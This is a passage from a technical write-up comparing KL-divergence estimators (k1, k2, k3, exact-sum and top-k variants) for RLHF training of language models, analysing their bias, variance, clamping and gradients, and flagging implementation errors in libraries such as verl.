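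In Ou and colleagues' Sudoku training runs, the reward stagnated at a low level with k3, while k2 gave stable learning and the highest reward. The k1 run fluctuated and then collapsed even though k1 contains no exponential, so exploding ratios cannot explain the whole pattern. The estimators also differ in their gradients, and this experiment does not separate the two effects.

### A measurement on film reviews

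Amini and colleagues measured how k3 behaves on responses from a real language model. Their reference was GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. They made the policy by training the reference to write positive reviews, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. A sentiment classifier chose the preferred response in each pair. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each from the policy.

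The next table gives the average estimate over all prompts and its standard deviation, for one, five and ten samples per prompt.

| Estimator | Estimate | SD, 1 sample | SD, 5 samples | SD, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| k3 (λ = 1) | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Coefficient fitted on 1,000 samples | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The labels of the two control-variate rows in the original table are easy to mix up, but the accompanying text makes clear that only the estimator with a coefficient of 1 is biased. The formulas show that Amini and colleagues define the ratio over whole strings, so their result is strong evidence against k3 on whole responses but little evidence about the per-token k3 in GRPO code.

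The standard deviations look small for a KL of 6.76 because they describe an average over 512 prompts. Multiplying by √512 gives single-response standard deviations of about 3.6 for k1 and about 57 for k3. If the log-ratio were normally distributed, the standard deviation of k1 at this KL would be √(2 × 6.76) ≈ 3.7, close to the 3.6 above. Under the same assumption, λ* is about 0.00002, which makes the estimator practically identical to k1 and explains why fitting the coefficient gained nothing.

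### Numerical error or missing samples

k3 is unbiased in theory, so the gap between 6.28 and 6.76 needs an explanation. Chance in the ordinary sense does not provide one. With 4,000 repetitions, the reported standard deviation of 2.54 implies a standard error of 0.04, and the gap is 12 times that. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing r − 1. They explain the high variance separately, by tail samples, which were often negative reviews that the model had found likely before its training.

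Those tail samples probably explain the bias as well. On any batch,

average of k3 − average of k1 = average of r − 1.

The gap of −0.48 therefore means that the sampled ratios averaged 0.52 instead of their expected value of 1. Any set of responses contributes to that expected value an amount equal to the set's probability under the reference. We would therefore expect an average of 0.52 if the samples had missed responses that make up nearly half of the reference's output. For example, the gap would be about this size if the reference wrote negative reviews about half the time and the policy had almost stopped writing them.

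Numerical error tends to raise the average of r rather than lower it. A ratio too large for the number format becomes infinite, which would raise the average, and a ratio too small becomes zero, which changes almost nothing. Random rounding errors in the log-ratio also raise the average slightly, because the exponential function is convex. The average could fall if the code dropped or capped extreme ratios, but Amini and colleagues do not mention doing this. A decoding filter such as top-p sampling would also lower the average, but it would normally pull k1 away from an estimate that computes each next-token KL exactly, and their two estimates agreed to two decimal places.

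Missing samples alone would not explain an average r of 0.52 if every prompt had a KL of 6.76 and normally distributed log-ratios. Half of the average of r would then come from responses that the policy produces about 1.2 times in 10,000. One set of 4,000 responses would often contain none of them, but 512 such sets together would contain about 240, and the overall average of r would be near 0.9. An average of 0.52 would require heavier tails than the normal distribution has, or some prompts with a much larger KL than the rest. Amini and colleagues do report large differences between prompts. The standard deviation of k3 was extremely large for a neutral and a negative prompt that they examined closely, and much smaller for a positive one.

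Recomputing the averages from the saved log-ratios at higher precision would test the numerical explanation. If the average of r stayed at 0.52, arithmetic would not be the cause.

### Sampling from the reference

The identity above makes the average of r a first check during training, and logging it takes almost no extra computation. An average far above 1 means that tail samples in the batch dominate k3. An average clearly below 1 means that the batch is missing tail samples. In the two-token example, a batch without the second token has an average of 0.901.

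The average of k3 on a batch can also fall at most 1 nat below the average of k1, because r cannot be negative. A shortfall of 1 nat hardly matters for a sequence KL of 50, but a per-token KL can be much smaller than 1 nat. If the KL per token is 0.002, even an average ratio of 0.998 could mean that k3 has missed the whole divergence.

A more reliable check is to generate some responses from the reference, score them under both models, and compute the fraction with a larger r than anything in the policy's batch. That fraction estimates how much of the average of r the batch has missed. In the two-token example, 100 draws from the reference contain the second token about ten times, which gives the missing 0.1. The extra generation takes time, but a few hundred responses at occasional checkpoints are enough to reveal a large gap. For per-token k3, the same check works at a fixed prefix by drawing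 single tokens from the reference.

### Choosing a different estimator

Drawing more samples always improves the k3 estimate in principle, but it is rarely a practical fix. In the two-token example, it takes about 4,600 draws to have a 99 percent chance of seeing the second token at least once.

A coefficient λ fitted on a pilot batch can be badly wrong if the batch contains no tail samples. Suppose we split the first token into two, each with probability 0.4995 under the policy, and with probabilities 0.54 and 0.36 under the reference. The rare token still has probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference. The best coefficient is then 0.05, but a pilot batch without the rare token contains only two ratios near 1 and gives 1.13. With that coefficient, the estimator's standard deviation is 13 times that of k1 and slightly larger than that of k3.

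Falling back to k1 is safer. For whole responses, this usually loses no precision because k3 rarely has an advantage there. For single tokens, it can make the estimate much less precise wherever the two distributions are close.

Using k3 for most tokens and switching to k1 whenever the sampled ratio is too large gives a badly biased estimate. If the code switches to k1 for ratios above 10 in the example with 0.999 and 0.001, the first token gets k3's value of 0.0053, the second gets k1's value of −4.605, and the mean is 0.0007 instead of 0.0997. Each estimator is unbiased only if it is used for every token the policy could sample at that position. The choice between them can therefore depend on the prefix or on a measurement from an earlier batch, but not on the sampled token.

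Summing over every possible next token avoids the problem at each position, provided that the code still has the full distributions.

### Clamping the ratio

Many implementations clamp the log-ratio, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. This prevents any single sample from dominating the estimate but introduces bias. The table shows the effect of limiting r to between 0.1 and 10 in the two-token example. The last column is the root mean squared error of an average over 100 draws.

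| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation | Error with 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0997 | 0.149 | 0.015 |
| k1, clamped | 0.1020 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| k2 | 0.0160 | 0.335 | 0.090 |
| k3 | 0.0997 | 2.98 | 0.298 |
| k3, clamped | 0.0120 | 0.21 | 0.090 |

Clamping the ratio lowers the mean of k3 by 88 percent but changes the mean of k1 by only 2.3 percent. This is because k3 depends directly on the ratio, which the clamp reduces from 100 to 10, while k1 depends on its logarithm, which falls from 4.6 to 2.3. Clamped k3 has a smaller error than the original k3, but unclamped k1 has one sixth the error of clamped k3.

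In nine batches out of ten, the second token is absent and k3 returns 0.0053 with or without the clamp. In the rest, the clamp cuts down the high values that would have balanced the low ones. A run with a clamped k3 can therefore log a smooth, low KL that is wrong by a large factor, and collecting more data will not correct it. If the estimate is a loss term, the clamp also sets its gradient to zero for the tokens where the policy has moved furthest below the reference.

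A theoretical analysis of clamping appeared in February 2026. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider the whole-response log-ratio, limited to the range from −τ to τ. (This is Kenton Tang, not the Tang of Tang and Munos.) They bound the difference between the objective measured on a finite sample and the true objective by a sum of three errors. One comes from the reward model. The other two depend on τ and pull in opposite directions:

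sampling error ≤ (1 + 2βτ) · α

clipping error ≤ β · average of the amount by which |log-ratio| exceeds τ.

For n prompts with K responses each, and a probability δ that the bound fails, α is √(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nK), which shrinks as the sample grows. The clipping error doesn't depend on n or K, so more data doesn't reduce it.

Minimizing the sum of the two means choosing τ so that a fraction 2α of the responses is clipped. With eight responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, this rule clips about 18 percent of responses for 512 prompts and 1.8 percent for 50,000. With 16 prompts or fewer, it sets τ to zero, which removes the penalty.

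That last case shows how cautious the rule is. It minimizes a worst-case bound that depends only on the range of the clipped values and ignores how much they vary, so it is likely to clip more than necessary. Tang and colleagues also note that their guarantee assumes a threshold fixed in advance, and they call choosing it from the same batch a heuristic. For an implementer, their most useful result is that the threshold should increase with the amount of data.

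The analysis covers only k1, and applying its bound to k3 would greatly understate the clipping error. In the two-token example, the log-ratio exceeds the limit by 2.3 once in a thousand draws, so the bound on the clipping error is 0.0023 before multiplying by β. The actual error for k3 is 0.088, which is 38 times larger.

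## Using the full next-token distribution

The estimators k1, k2 and k3 use only the probability of the sampled token, but the policy computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary in order to sample one. Code that has both models' full distributions can sum over the vocabulary to get the next-token KL exactly. The remaining sampling noise comes only from the text before each position.

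### Averaging out the next token

For a whole response, k1 is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Once the prefix is fixed, the average of the next log-ratio over all possible tokens is the next-token KL,

Dₜ = Σ over tokens v of π(v | prefix) · log(π(v | prefix) / π_ref(v | prefix)).

Amini and colleagues replace each sampled log-ratio with this average, so the estimate for one response is D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …, up to and including the token that ends it. Replacing a random quantity with its average given part of the sample is called Rao-Blackwellization.

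The estimate is unbiased because, by the chain rule, averaging this sum over responses from the policy gives the sequence KL. It is never negative because each Dₜ is a KL divergence.

In the earlier two-token response, the estimator returns 0.359 if the first token is "yes", 0.659 if it is "no" and 1.259 if it is "maybe". The mean is 0.425, which is the sequence KL, and the standard deviation is 0.14. The standard deviation of k1 is about 0.35 even without its noise at the second step.

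Summing over the vocabulary also makes k1 and k3 equal, because the control variate r − 1 averages to exactly zero over the full distribution. For the pair of tokens with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 under the policy, both give 0.0997 whether or not the rare token is sampled. The full sum does not remove the bias in k2, which comes from its formula.

The remaining randomness comes from the prefixes. A rare token can still matter if it leads to text on which the models' distributions differ greatly. If "maybe" led to a continuation with a total KL of 50, it would contribute 0.5 to the sequence KL, and a batch of 100 responses would not contain it 37 percent of the time.

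### Is it ever noisier than k1?

At any position, the exact sum has no more variance than the sampled log-ratio, because averaging over part of the randomness never increases variance. Amini and colleagues state a theorem that extends this result to whole responses, but a small example contradicts it.

Suppose the policy starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, while the reference gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. After A, the policy always produces the same token, which has probability 0.25 under the reference. After B, the two models have identical next-token distributions. Every response is 2.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, so k1 always returns log 2.5 = 0.916, the exact KL. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator returns 1.609 after A and 0.223 after B, so its standard deviation is 0.69.

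The proof fails where it treats separate draws for each position as one response. In a single response, a low log-ratio at one token can offset a high KL later, and averaging each position separately removes this offset. The matching theorem for the gradient relies on the same step.

The example is contrived, and in measurements on real models the new estimator varied less than k1. On the film-review model described earlier, its standard deviation was 0.11 with one sample per prompt, compared with 0.16 for k1. With ten samples, it was 0.03 compared with 0.05. Based on the single-sample figures, k1 needs about twice as many responses for the same precision. Amini and colleagues also tried the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct response according to its chance of appearing in the batch, but it did no better than k1.

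The gain over per-token k3 can be much smaller. In the earlier 200-token response with close distributions at every position, per-token k3 already removes almost all of k1's noise, so the exact sum reduces it only slightly further. The exact sum helps most at positions where k3 occasionally takes very large values.

### Time and memory

Summing the KL over the full vocabulary adds little computation. The model's output layer already does several thousand multiplications to score each vocabulary token, one for each number in an internal vector, and the KL sum adds only a few operations per token. Amini and colleagues conclude that the overall running time grows at the same rate with either estimator.

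Memory is the larger problem. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives the vocabulary size of modern models as 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, one full distribution takes 260 to 520 kilobytes, so a response of 10,000 tokens needs 2.6 to 5.2 gigabytes for each model. Storing only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens takes 20 kilobytes.

When the KL is only being logged, code can process a response in slices and discard each distribution after computing its KL. This is harder if the reference model runs on a different machine, because that machine would have to send the full distributions over the network. It is also harder if the KL is a loss term, because the code needs the policy's probabilities again to compute the gradient.

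### The gradient and its missing term

The sequence KL is a sum over all prefixes of the probability of reaching the prefix times the next-token KL there. Differentiating that product gives two parts:

gradient = average over responses of Σₜ [∇Dₜ + Dₜ · ∇log π(prefix before t)].

The first part changes the next-token probabilities at the prefixes the policy visits, and the second changes how often it visits them. Automatic differentiation of the exact sum on sampled responses gives only the first part, because it treats the sampled prefixes as fixed. Tang and Munos make the same point about token-level losses in general, which give at best a partial derivative of the sequence KL.

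The table shows the size of the difference for the two-token response. It gives the derivative of the sequence KL with respect to each first-step logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

| First token | First part only | Prefix part | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.169 | −0.053 | 0.116 |
| no | −0.136 | 0.044 | −0.092 |
| maybe | −0.033 | 0.008 | −0.024 |

Without the prefix part, the penalty pushes "yes" down 46 percent too hard because it doesn't account for the second step after "yes", where the models nearly agree.

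The term is easy to omit, even in a written derivation. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to match the predictions it makes after seeing a demonstration. They define the loss as the KL over whole responses, but their gradient formula has only the first part. The missing part can be included in code by adding to the loss each sampled token's log-probability times the sum of the later Dₜ, with that sum held constant during differentiation. Zhang and Ba leave this part out deliberately because they penalize each token separately.

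### A mistake in trust-region code

PPO takes several steps on a batch sampled from an older copy of the policy, π_old. According to Amini and colleagues, open-source PPO libraries estimate the penalty on such a batch as

(π(y) / π_old(y)) · log(π_old(y) / π_ref(y)).

The first factor is an importance weight, which turns an average over the old policy's samples into an estimate of the average under the current policy. The average of the whole expression is KL(π‖π_ref) minus KL(π‖π_old). The libraries can leave out the second term because PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves from its old copy.

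Amini and colleagues warn that replacing the log-ratio at each position with the exact next-token KL between π_old and π_ref biases this estimate, because the inner sum then averages the next token over the old policy instead of the current one.

With a one-token response, the inner sum is a constant and the weights average to 1, so the penalty has the same average for any current policy and its gradient averages to zero. With longer responses, the current policy affects the penalty only through the prefixes it reaches, so the code's gradient includes the prefix term but omits the term from the next-token KLs themselves. The correct version multiplies the weight by the exact next-token KLs between the current policy and the reference.

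### Does it improve training?

Amini and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews with each estimator, using a variant of REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method. They did five runs per estimator. Reward and KL varied widely across the runs that used k1, while every run with the new estimator reached high reward and a moderate KL.

They then trained 18 models per estimator with β between 0.01 and 0.1 and looked at the frontier, the points that no other point beats on both reward and KL. The new estimator accounted for 76 percent of the points on the frontier and 95 percent of those with a KL below 5. Both results were statistically significant in a permutation test.

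The two percentages can't both be right if each model contributes only one point, so the frontier presumably includes several checkpoints from each run. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the test could overstate how certain the result is. The comparison also uses only one small model, and its only baseline is k1, so it does not show an advantage over per-token k3.

Evidence from distillation is less favorable and shows that less noise in the KL does not always change the outcome. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher, which takes the place of the reference in the KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) repeated its main experiments with one extra token drawn at each position instead of the full sum, and found the same patterns.

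### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Most of the probability at each position usually belongs to a few tokens, so code can save memory by summing exactly over those and sampling from the rest. Zhang and Ba propose an estimator that does this without introducing bias. Here is a four-token vocabulary with k = 2:

| Token | π | π_ref | log(π/π_ref) | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.405 | 0.243 |
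| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.511 | −0.031 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.20 | −1.609 | −0.064 |
| Total | | | | 0.148 |

The code first adds the contributions of the two most likely tokens, A and B, which gives 0.243. It then draws one token from the tail in proportion to the policy's probabilities, which gives C 60 percent of the time and D 40 percent. Finally, it multiplies the drawn token's log-ratio by the total probability of the tail, 0.10, and adds the result to 0.243.

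The estimate is 0.243 − 0.051 = 0.192 if it draws C and 0.243 − 0.161 = 0.082 if it draws D. The expected value is 0.148, the exact KL. The method is unbiased whichever tokens are in the exact sum, and choosing the most likely ones keeps the variance low. With k = 0 it becomes ordinary sampling, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it becomes the exact sum.

The tail token is an extra draw, separate from the token in the response. An implementation could instead reuse the response's token and add a tail term only when that token falls outside the top k, but in this example those rare corrections are ten times as large. The next table compares these options with three shortcuts that involve no sampling.

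| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.148 | 0.443 |
| k3 | 0.148 | 0.460 |
| Top-k with a separate tail token | 0.148 | 0.054 |
| Top-k reusing the response's token | 0.148 | 0.332 |
| Truncated: A and B only | 0.243 | 0 |
| Renormalized: A and B rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Bucket: C and D merged into one token | 0.133 | 0 |

Renormalizing does worst because the policy has mainly moved probability from the tail to the top tokens, and rescaling removes that shift from the estimate. *ResOPD* (Yang, Xing et al., 2026) shows that a renormalized loss also has zero gradient for every omitted logit. The tail bucket preserves the total probability moved and loses only the changes within the tail, so it can underestimate the KL but never overestimate it.

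### The correction term

The top-k estimate needs one more term to have the right gradient. The gradient of π · log(π/π_ref) is (log(π/π_ref) + 1) · ∇π. Over the whole vocabulary, the ∇π terms from the "+ 1" sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. In the top-k estimate, the exact sum includes these terms for the top k tokens, but Zhang and Ba's tail term has none to cancel them. The estimate's gradient therefore has an extra term equal to the gradient of the top k tokens' total probability.

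To remove it, they subtract

Δ = Σ over the top k of [π(j) − π(j) held constant].

This is always zero, so it doesn't change the estimate, but its derivative is exactly the leftover part. In the four-token example, the average gradients with respect to the logits are:

| Token | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.154 | 0.214 |
| B | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| C | −0.040 | −0.094 |
| D | −0.070 | −0.106 |

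The corrected column gives the exact gradient of the next-token KL. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so omitting the correction shifts extra probability from A and B to the tail, even when the policy already equals the reference and the true gradient is zero.

This bias was useful in Zhang and Ba's experiments, which trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. The model's average accuracy over seven question sets was 36.4 percent with the unbiased top-k reverse KL and 42.5 percent with a version that deliberately kept the Δ effect to encourage exploration. An implementer can reasonably want that effect, but should add it deliberately rather than by forgetting a term.

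### Results with top-k estimates

All of these search runs used a moving average of the policy's own parameters as the reference, so the reference slowly followed the policy. k3 scored 34.8 percent, top-k reverse KL 36.4 percent and top-k forward KL 42.3 percent. The estimator may not explain all of forward KL's 7.5-point gain over k3, because that run also used half the learning rate. Reverse KL, the intended penalty in RLHF, gained only 1.6 points, which suggests that lower variance alone does not produce the larger improvement.

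Zhang and Ba also tested what the tail term adds. With k = 32, forward KL scored 42.2 percent with the truncated sum alone and 42.3 percent with the tail. For the reverse KL with the Δ effect, reusing the response's token for the tail scored 41.6 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for a separate draw.

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite for reverse KL. It merges the tail into a bucket, and removing that bucket made results worse even though it contributed little to the total KL. The results may disagree because a teacher can differ from its student far more than a moving average differs from the policy it follows. The KL also provides more of the training signal in distillation, while Zhang and Ba gave it a weight of only 0.001.

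Yang and colleagues address the case where the code must reuse the response's token because the teacher returns only its top k probabilities and the value for that token. Even when the top k cover 98.4 percent of the probability, a response of 30,000 tokens has more than 460 tail tokens, each causing a spike in the gradient. To reduce these spikes, they use a control variate. They compute the bucket's gradient exactly at every position, and when a tail token appears, they add only the difference between its gradient and the bucket's prediction.

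At fixed prefixes with k = 4, the top-k method with the control variate cut the total variance of the gradient by 52 to 75 percent compared with using the sampled token alone. In mathematics training, it scored 4.4 points higher on average than the top-k method without the control variate. Those training runs sampled with top-p filtering, so neither method was strictly unbiased there.

### When to drop the tail

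Dropping the tail replaces noise with a fixed bias, so it makes most sense with a large k and a small batch. Zhang and Ba tested this on artificial distributions over 32,000 tokens. The full top-k estimator, which keeps the tail term, always had lower gradient error than plain sampling, but it beat the truncated sum only above a certain number of samples. They suggest keeping the tail term when k is small and considering the truncated sum when k is large.

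The top k tokens can cover most of the probability even when k is fairly small. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that the teacher's top 16 tokens held most of it and took 144 mebibytes per batch.

Leaving out the tail can cause a large error even when the tail holds little probability. In the four-token example, the tail holds only 10 percent of the policy's probability, but leaving it out raises the KL estimate by 64 percent. A better check is to compare the truncated sum with the bucket's contribution, m · log(m/m_ref), where m and m_ref are the tail's total probabilities under the two models. The code can compute this from the top k probabilities alone. Here it is −0.110, which is close to the true tail contribution of −0.095 and too large to ignore next to the truncated sum of 0.243.

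The error from omitting tokens also depends on the direction of the KL. Suppose two tokens have policy probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Keeping only the first token gives a reverse KL of 0.104 instead of 0.0997, an error of 5 percent, but a forward KL of −0.094 instead of 0.367. Truncation can be accurate for the reverse KL when the policy rarely produces the omitted tokens, but for the forward KL the reference must rarely produce them as well.

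If the tail is too large to drop, the bucket is an alternative that takes little compute and adds no noise. A truncated loss also needs the Δ correction, because without it training shifts probability toward the omitted tokens.

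## Putting the estimate in the reward or in the loss

To update the policy with a KL estimate, the code can either subtract β times the estimate from the reward as a fixed number ("in reward") or add β times the estimate to the training loss and differentiate it ("in loss"). The two placements give different gradients from the same estimate, and for some estimators one placement has no effect or pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

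A single token sampled from the current policy is enough to show this, though the example omits effects across later tokens and samples from older policies.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let f(y) be the estimate that the code computes for a sampled token y. Its average under the policy is the sum of π(y) · f(y) over all tokens. The parameters affect both π and f, so the product rule gives two terms:

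gradient of the average of f = average of ∇f(y) + average of f(y) · ∇log π(y).

The second term uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π, which turns a sum over the vocabulary into an average we can estimate from samples. The vector ∇log π(y), called the score, is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest.

The first term is the path-wise part of the gradient and the second is the score-function part. Shah and colleagues match each part to one of the two placements. Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the path-wise part, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled token as fixed. Putting it in the reward gives only the score-function part, because a policy gradient multiplies the reward by the score without differentiating the reward.

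If f is an unbiased estimate of the KL for every setting of the parameters, the two parts add up to the gradient of the KL, but either part alone may not equal that gradient.

The score averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Adding a constant to whatever multiplies the score therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged.

### Each estimator in each placement

**k1.** The derivative of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) is the score, since the reference does not depend on the parameters. This is why k1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, as shown earlier. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that each sample's gradient is also independent of the reference, so the term adds noise and no regularization.

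Because k1's path-wise part averages to zero, its score-function part must be the whole gradient of the KL. With k1 in the reward, the code thus gets the correct answer on average:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = average of log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π.

By the chain rule, the gradient of k2, ½(log π − log π_ref)², is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π. Putting k1 in the reward gives the same expression on every sample, not only on average. Liu and colleagues present their paper as the first to prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent, although Tang and Munos had already shown that differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient.

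k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but putting it in the loss gives an unbiased gradient because its bias affects only the part of the gradient that the loss leaves out. Putting k2 in the reward gives only that omitted part, whose average is the gradient of k2's bias. Adding that part to the loss gradient would therefore introduce bias.

**k3.** The derivative of r is −r times the score, so the derivative of r − 1 − log r is (1 − r) · ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero. The factor r converts an average over the policy into one over the reference, which leaves

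−average over y from π_ref of ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

So k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL, although its value estimates the reverse KL. All the gradient comes from the control variate r − 1. Tang and Munos show that with a coefficient λ on the control variate, the average gradient is λ times that of the forward KL. Tuning λ to reduce noise in the value would also change the penalty's strength. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the best λ for estimating the value was 0.048, which would cut the penalty's gradient to about a twentieth of what k3 gives.

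When k3 is used in the reward, the expected gradient of the penalty is the reverse KL gradient, which comes from the −log r term, minus the forward KL gradient, which comes from the r term.

The next table applies these results to three pairs of two-token distributions. Each number is the average derivative of the penalty with respect to the first token's logit. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction, so a positive number means the first token becomes less likely.

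| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Close pair | Tail example | Tail example, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Reference π_ref | | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001 |
| k1 in loss | zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k1 in reward | reverse KL | −0.1014 | 0.0047 | −0.424 |
| k2 in loss | reverse KL | −0.1014 | 0.0047 | −0.424 |
| k2 in reward | bias of k2 | −0.0021 | −0.0106 | −0.954 |
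| k3 in loss | forward KL | −0.1000 | 0.0990 | −0.099 |
| k3 in reward | reverse − forward | −0.0014 | −0.0943 | −0.325 |

The score with respect to the first token's logit is 1 − π(first) if the policy draws the first token and −π(first) if it draws the second. For k1 in reward on the tail example, the average of the multiplier times the score is 0.999 × 0.104 × 0.001 + 0.001 × (−4.605) × (−0.999) = 0.0047. For k3 in loss, the multipliers 0.104 and −4.605 become 0.099 and −99, and the average becomes 0.0990.

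When the policy is close to the reference, using k3 in the loss is nearly correct, because the two directions of the KL agree to second order. In the close pair, it is off by only 1.4 percent.

### Why k3 in reward pushes the wrong way

In the tail example, the policy produces the second token far less often than the reference does, so the penalty should make that token more likely. Putting k3 in the reward instead makes it less likely, with a gradient 20 times as large as the correct one.

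This happens because k3 is large whenever the two probabilities differ a lot, whichever is larger. Its value for the second token is 94.4, so when the policy occasionally produces that token, the code subtracts 94.4β from the reward. The policy learns to avoid a token that it should produce more often. k2 has the same problem when used in the reward. k1 does not, because its value for the token is −4.605, so the code adds 4.605β to the reward.

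Putting k3 in the reward effectively minimizes KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π), which has no lower bound. If the policy's probability for some token falls toward zero while the reference's does not, KL(π_ref‖π) grows without limit and the difference goes to minus infinity. Near the reference, the two terms almost cancel, so there is hardly any pull back toward it. In the close pair, the pull is 1.4 percent of what it should be. The setting can therefore look harmless early in a run and become destructive once the policy has narrowed.

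Shah and colleagues measured these biases on a model of binary sequences small enough to compute the exact gradient. Each token's probability depends on how many ones came before it. Over 200 trials with 1,000 sampled sequences each, k1 in reward had low bias, while k3 had high bias and high variance in both placements. k3 in reward had the largest bias. k1 in loss had fairly low variance but high bias, because its gradient estimates stayed near zero instead of near the true gradient.

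### Why k3 in loss is too weak on new outputs

In the swapped example, the policy gives a 10 percent probability to a token that the reference almost never produces. This is when the penalty matters most for stopping a policy from exploiting its reward model. The correct derivative is −0.424, but k3 in the loss gives −0.099, less than a quarter as much.

Liu and colleagues explain this by comparing what multiplies the score. The correct multiplier is log(π/π_ref), or −log r. With k3 in loss it is 1 − r, which is the first-order Taylor approximation of −log r around r = 1:

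| How the probabilities compare | Correct multiplier, −log r | k3 in loss, 1 − r |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times as likely under the policy | 13.8 | 1.00 |
| 100 times as likely under the policy | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 100 times as likely under the reference | −4.6 | −99 |

The multiplier for k3 never exceeds 1, so it is nearly the same for a token that has become 100 times as likely as for one that has become a million times as likely. For tokens that have become less likely, its magnitude grows much too fast. Liu and colleagues also note that a large χ² makes this gradient noisy, just as it makes k3's value noisy. In the tail example, the single-sample gradient has a standard deviation of 3.13 with k3 in the loss and 0.15 with the correct multiplier.

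The correct gradient also depends heavily on tail samples. In the tail example, 98 percent of its average comes from the second token. A batch of 100 draws without that token gives 0.0001 with either multiplier, about a fiftieth of the true derivative. k1 estimated the KL fairly well on such batches, so the logged KL can look reasonable even when the gradient estimate is far too small.

An estimator with a noisy value can also have a gradient with little noise. In the close pair, the standard deviation of k1's value is ten times the KL, but the gradient from k1 in the reward has a standard deviation of only a tenth of its average. A larger vocabulary would make this gradient noisier, but the example shows that the noise in an estimator's value is a poor guide to the noise in its gradient.

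For extra stability, Liu and colleagues suggest a penalty from the MiniMax-01 model, which uses π − π_ref as the multiplier. The multiplier always lies between −1 and 1, but the penalty is very weak on rare tokens. In both versions of the tail example, it gives about 4 percent of the correct derivative. Whole responses have tiny probabilities under both models, so their multiplier would be practically zero. The penalty therefore makes sense only for single tokens, although Liu and colleagues derive it for whole responses.

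### Repairing k3

Zhang and Ba propose two loss terms that have both the correct value and the correct average gradient. They use the factor

ρ = π(y) / stop-gradient(π(y)),

which always equals 1 but has the score as its derivative. Multiplying an estimate by ρ leaves its value unchanged and adds the score-function part to its gradient.

- K3++ is ρ · k3. Differentiating it gives both parts of k3's gradient.
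- K4 is ρ · stop-gradient(k1). It gives the gradient of k1 in reward, but as a loss term.

The open-source training library verl has a third version, which it calls "k3+". It returns

k2 − stop-gradient(k2) + stop-gradient(k3).

The two k2 terms cancel in the value, so the code logs k3, but only the first k2 term has a gradient. This is a straight-through estimator. According to a comment in the code, it is used because k1 and k3 have the right expected value but the wrong expected gradient, while k2 has the right expected gradient.

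All three repairs give the same gradient on every sample. For K3++, the calculation is

(1 − r) · ∇log π + (r − 1 − log r) · ∇log π = −log r · ∇log π.

The terms that came from r − 1 have disappeared. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reaches the same result from a general formula for f-divergences, where k3's own term for the current token reduces to the plain log-ratio. The control variate makes the KL measurement less noisy when the distributions are close, but it does not affect the correct gradient. Repairing k3 in this way therefore gives exactly the gradient of k1 in reward, although the logged value is different.

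Shah and colleagues describe another repair: putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss. For a single token choice, this also gives both parts of the gradient. With k1, the result is correct on average, but each sample's gradient contains an unnecessary score term. With k3, the control variate happens to cancel that term.

### Traps in the code

Each "+" option in verl originally crashed on the first training step that used the KL, according to the pull request that fixed the problem, by MaxwellJryao (2026), in *[algo] fix*. The function that computes the value did not recognize names ending in "+". The fix, merged in April 2026, removes the suffix before the lookup and adds two tests. One checks that each "+" option returns the same value as the plain version, and the other checks that k3+ has the gradient of k2.

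The pull request also gives a sample command that uses k3+ in the reward, but the straight-through version is useful only as a loss term. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number and the code uses only its value, so k3+ gives the same result as plain k3.

verl also caps the value of plain k3 at 10, so the derivative is zero for every token with r above about 13.6. In the tail example, the second token then contributes nothing, and the average derivative with k3 in loss falls from 0.0990 to 0.0001, which changes the penalty from 21 times too strong to nearly 50 times too weak. k3+ avoids this because its gradient comes from k2, which verl does not cap.

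### Reducing the noise with a baseline

A baseline does for the gradient what the control variate does for the measurement. Since the score averages to zero, the code can subtract any number v from the log-ratio, provided that v does not depend on the sampled token:

(log(π/π_ref) − v) · ∇log π.

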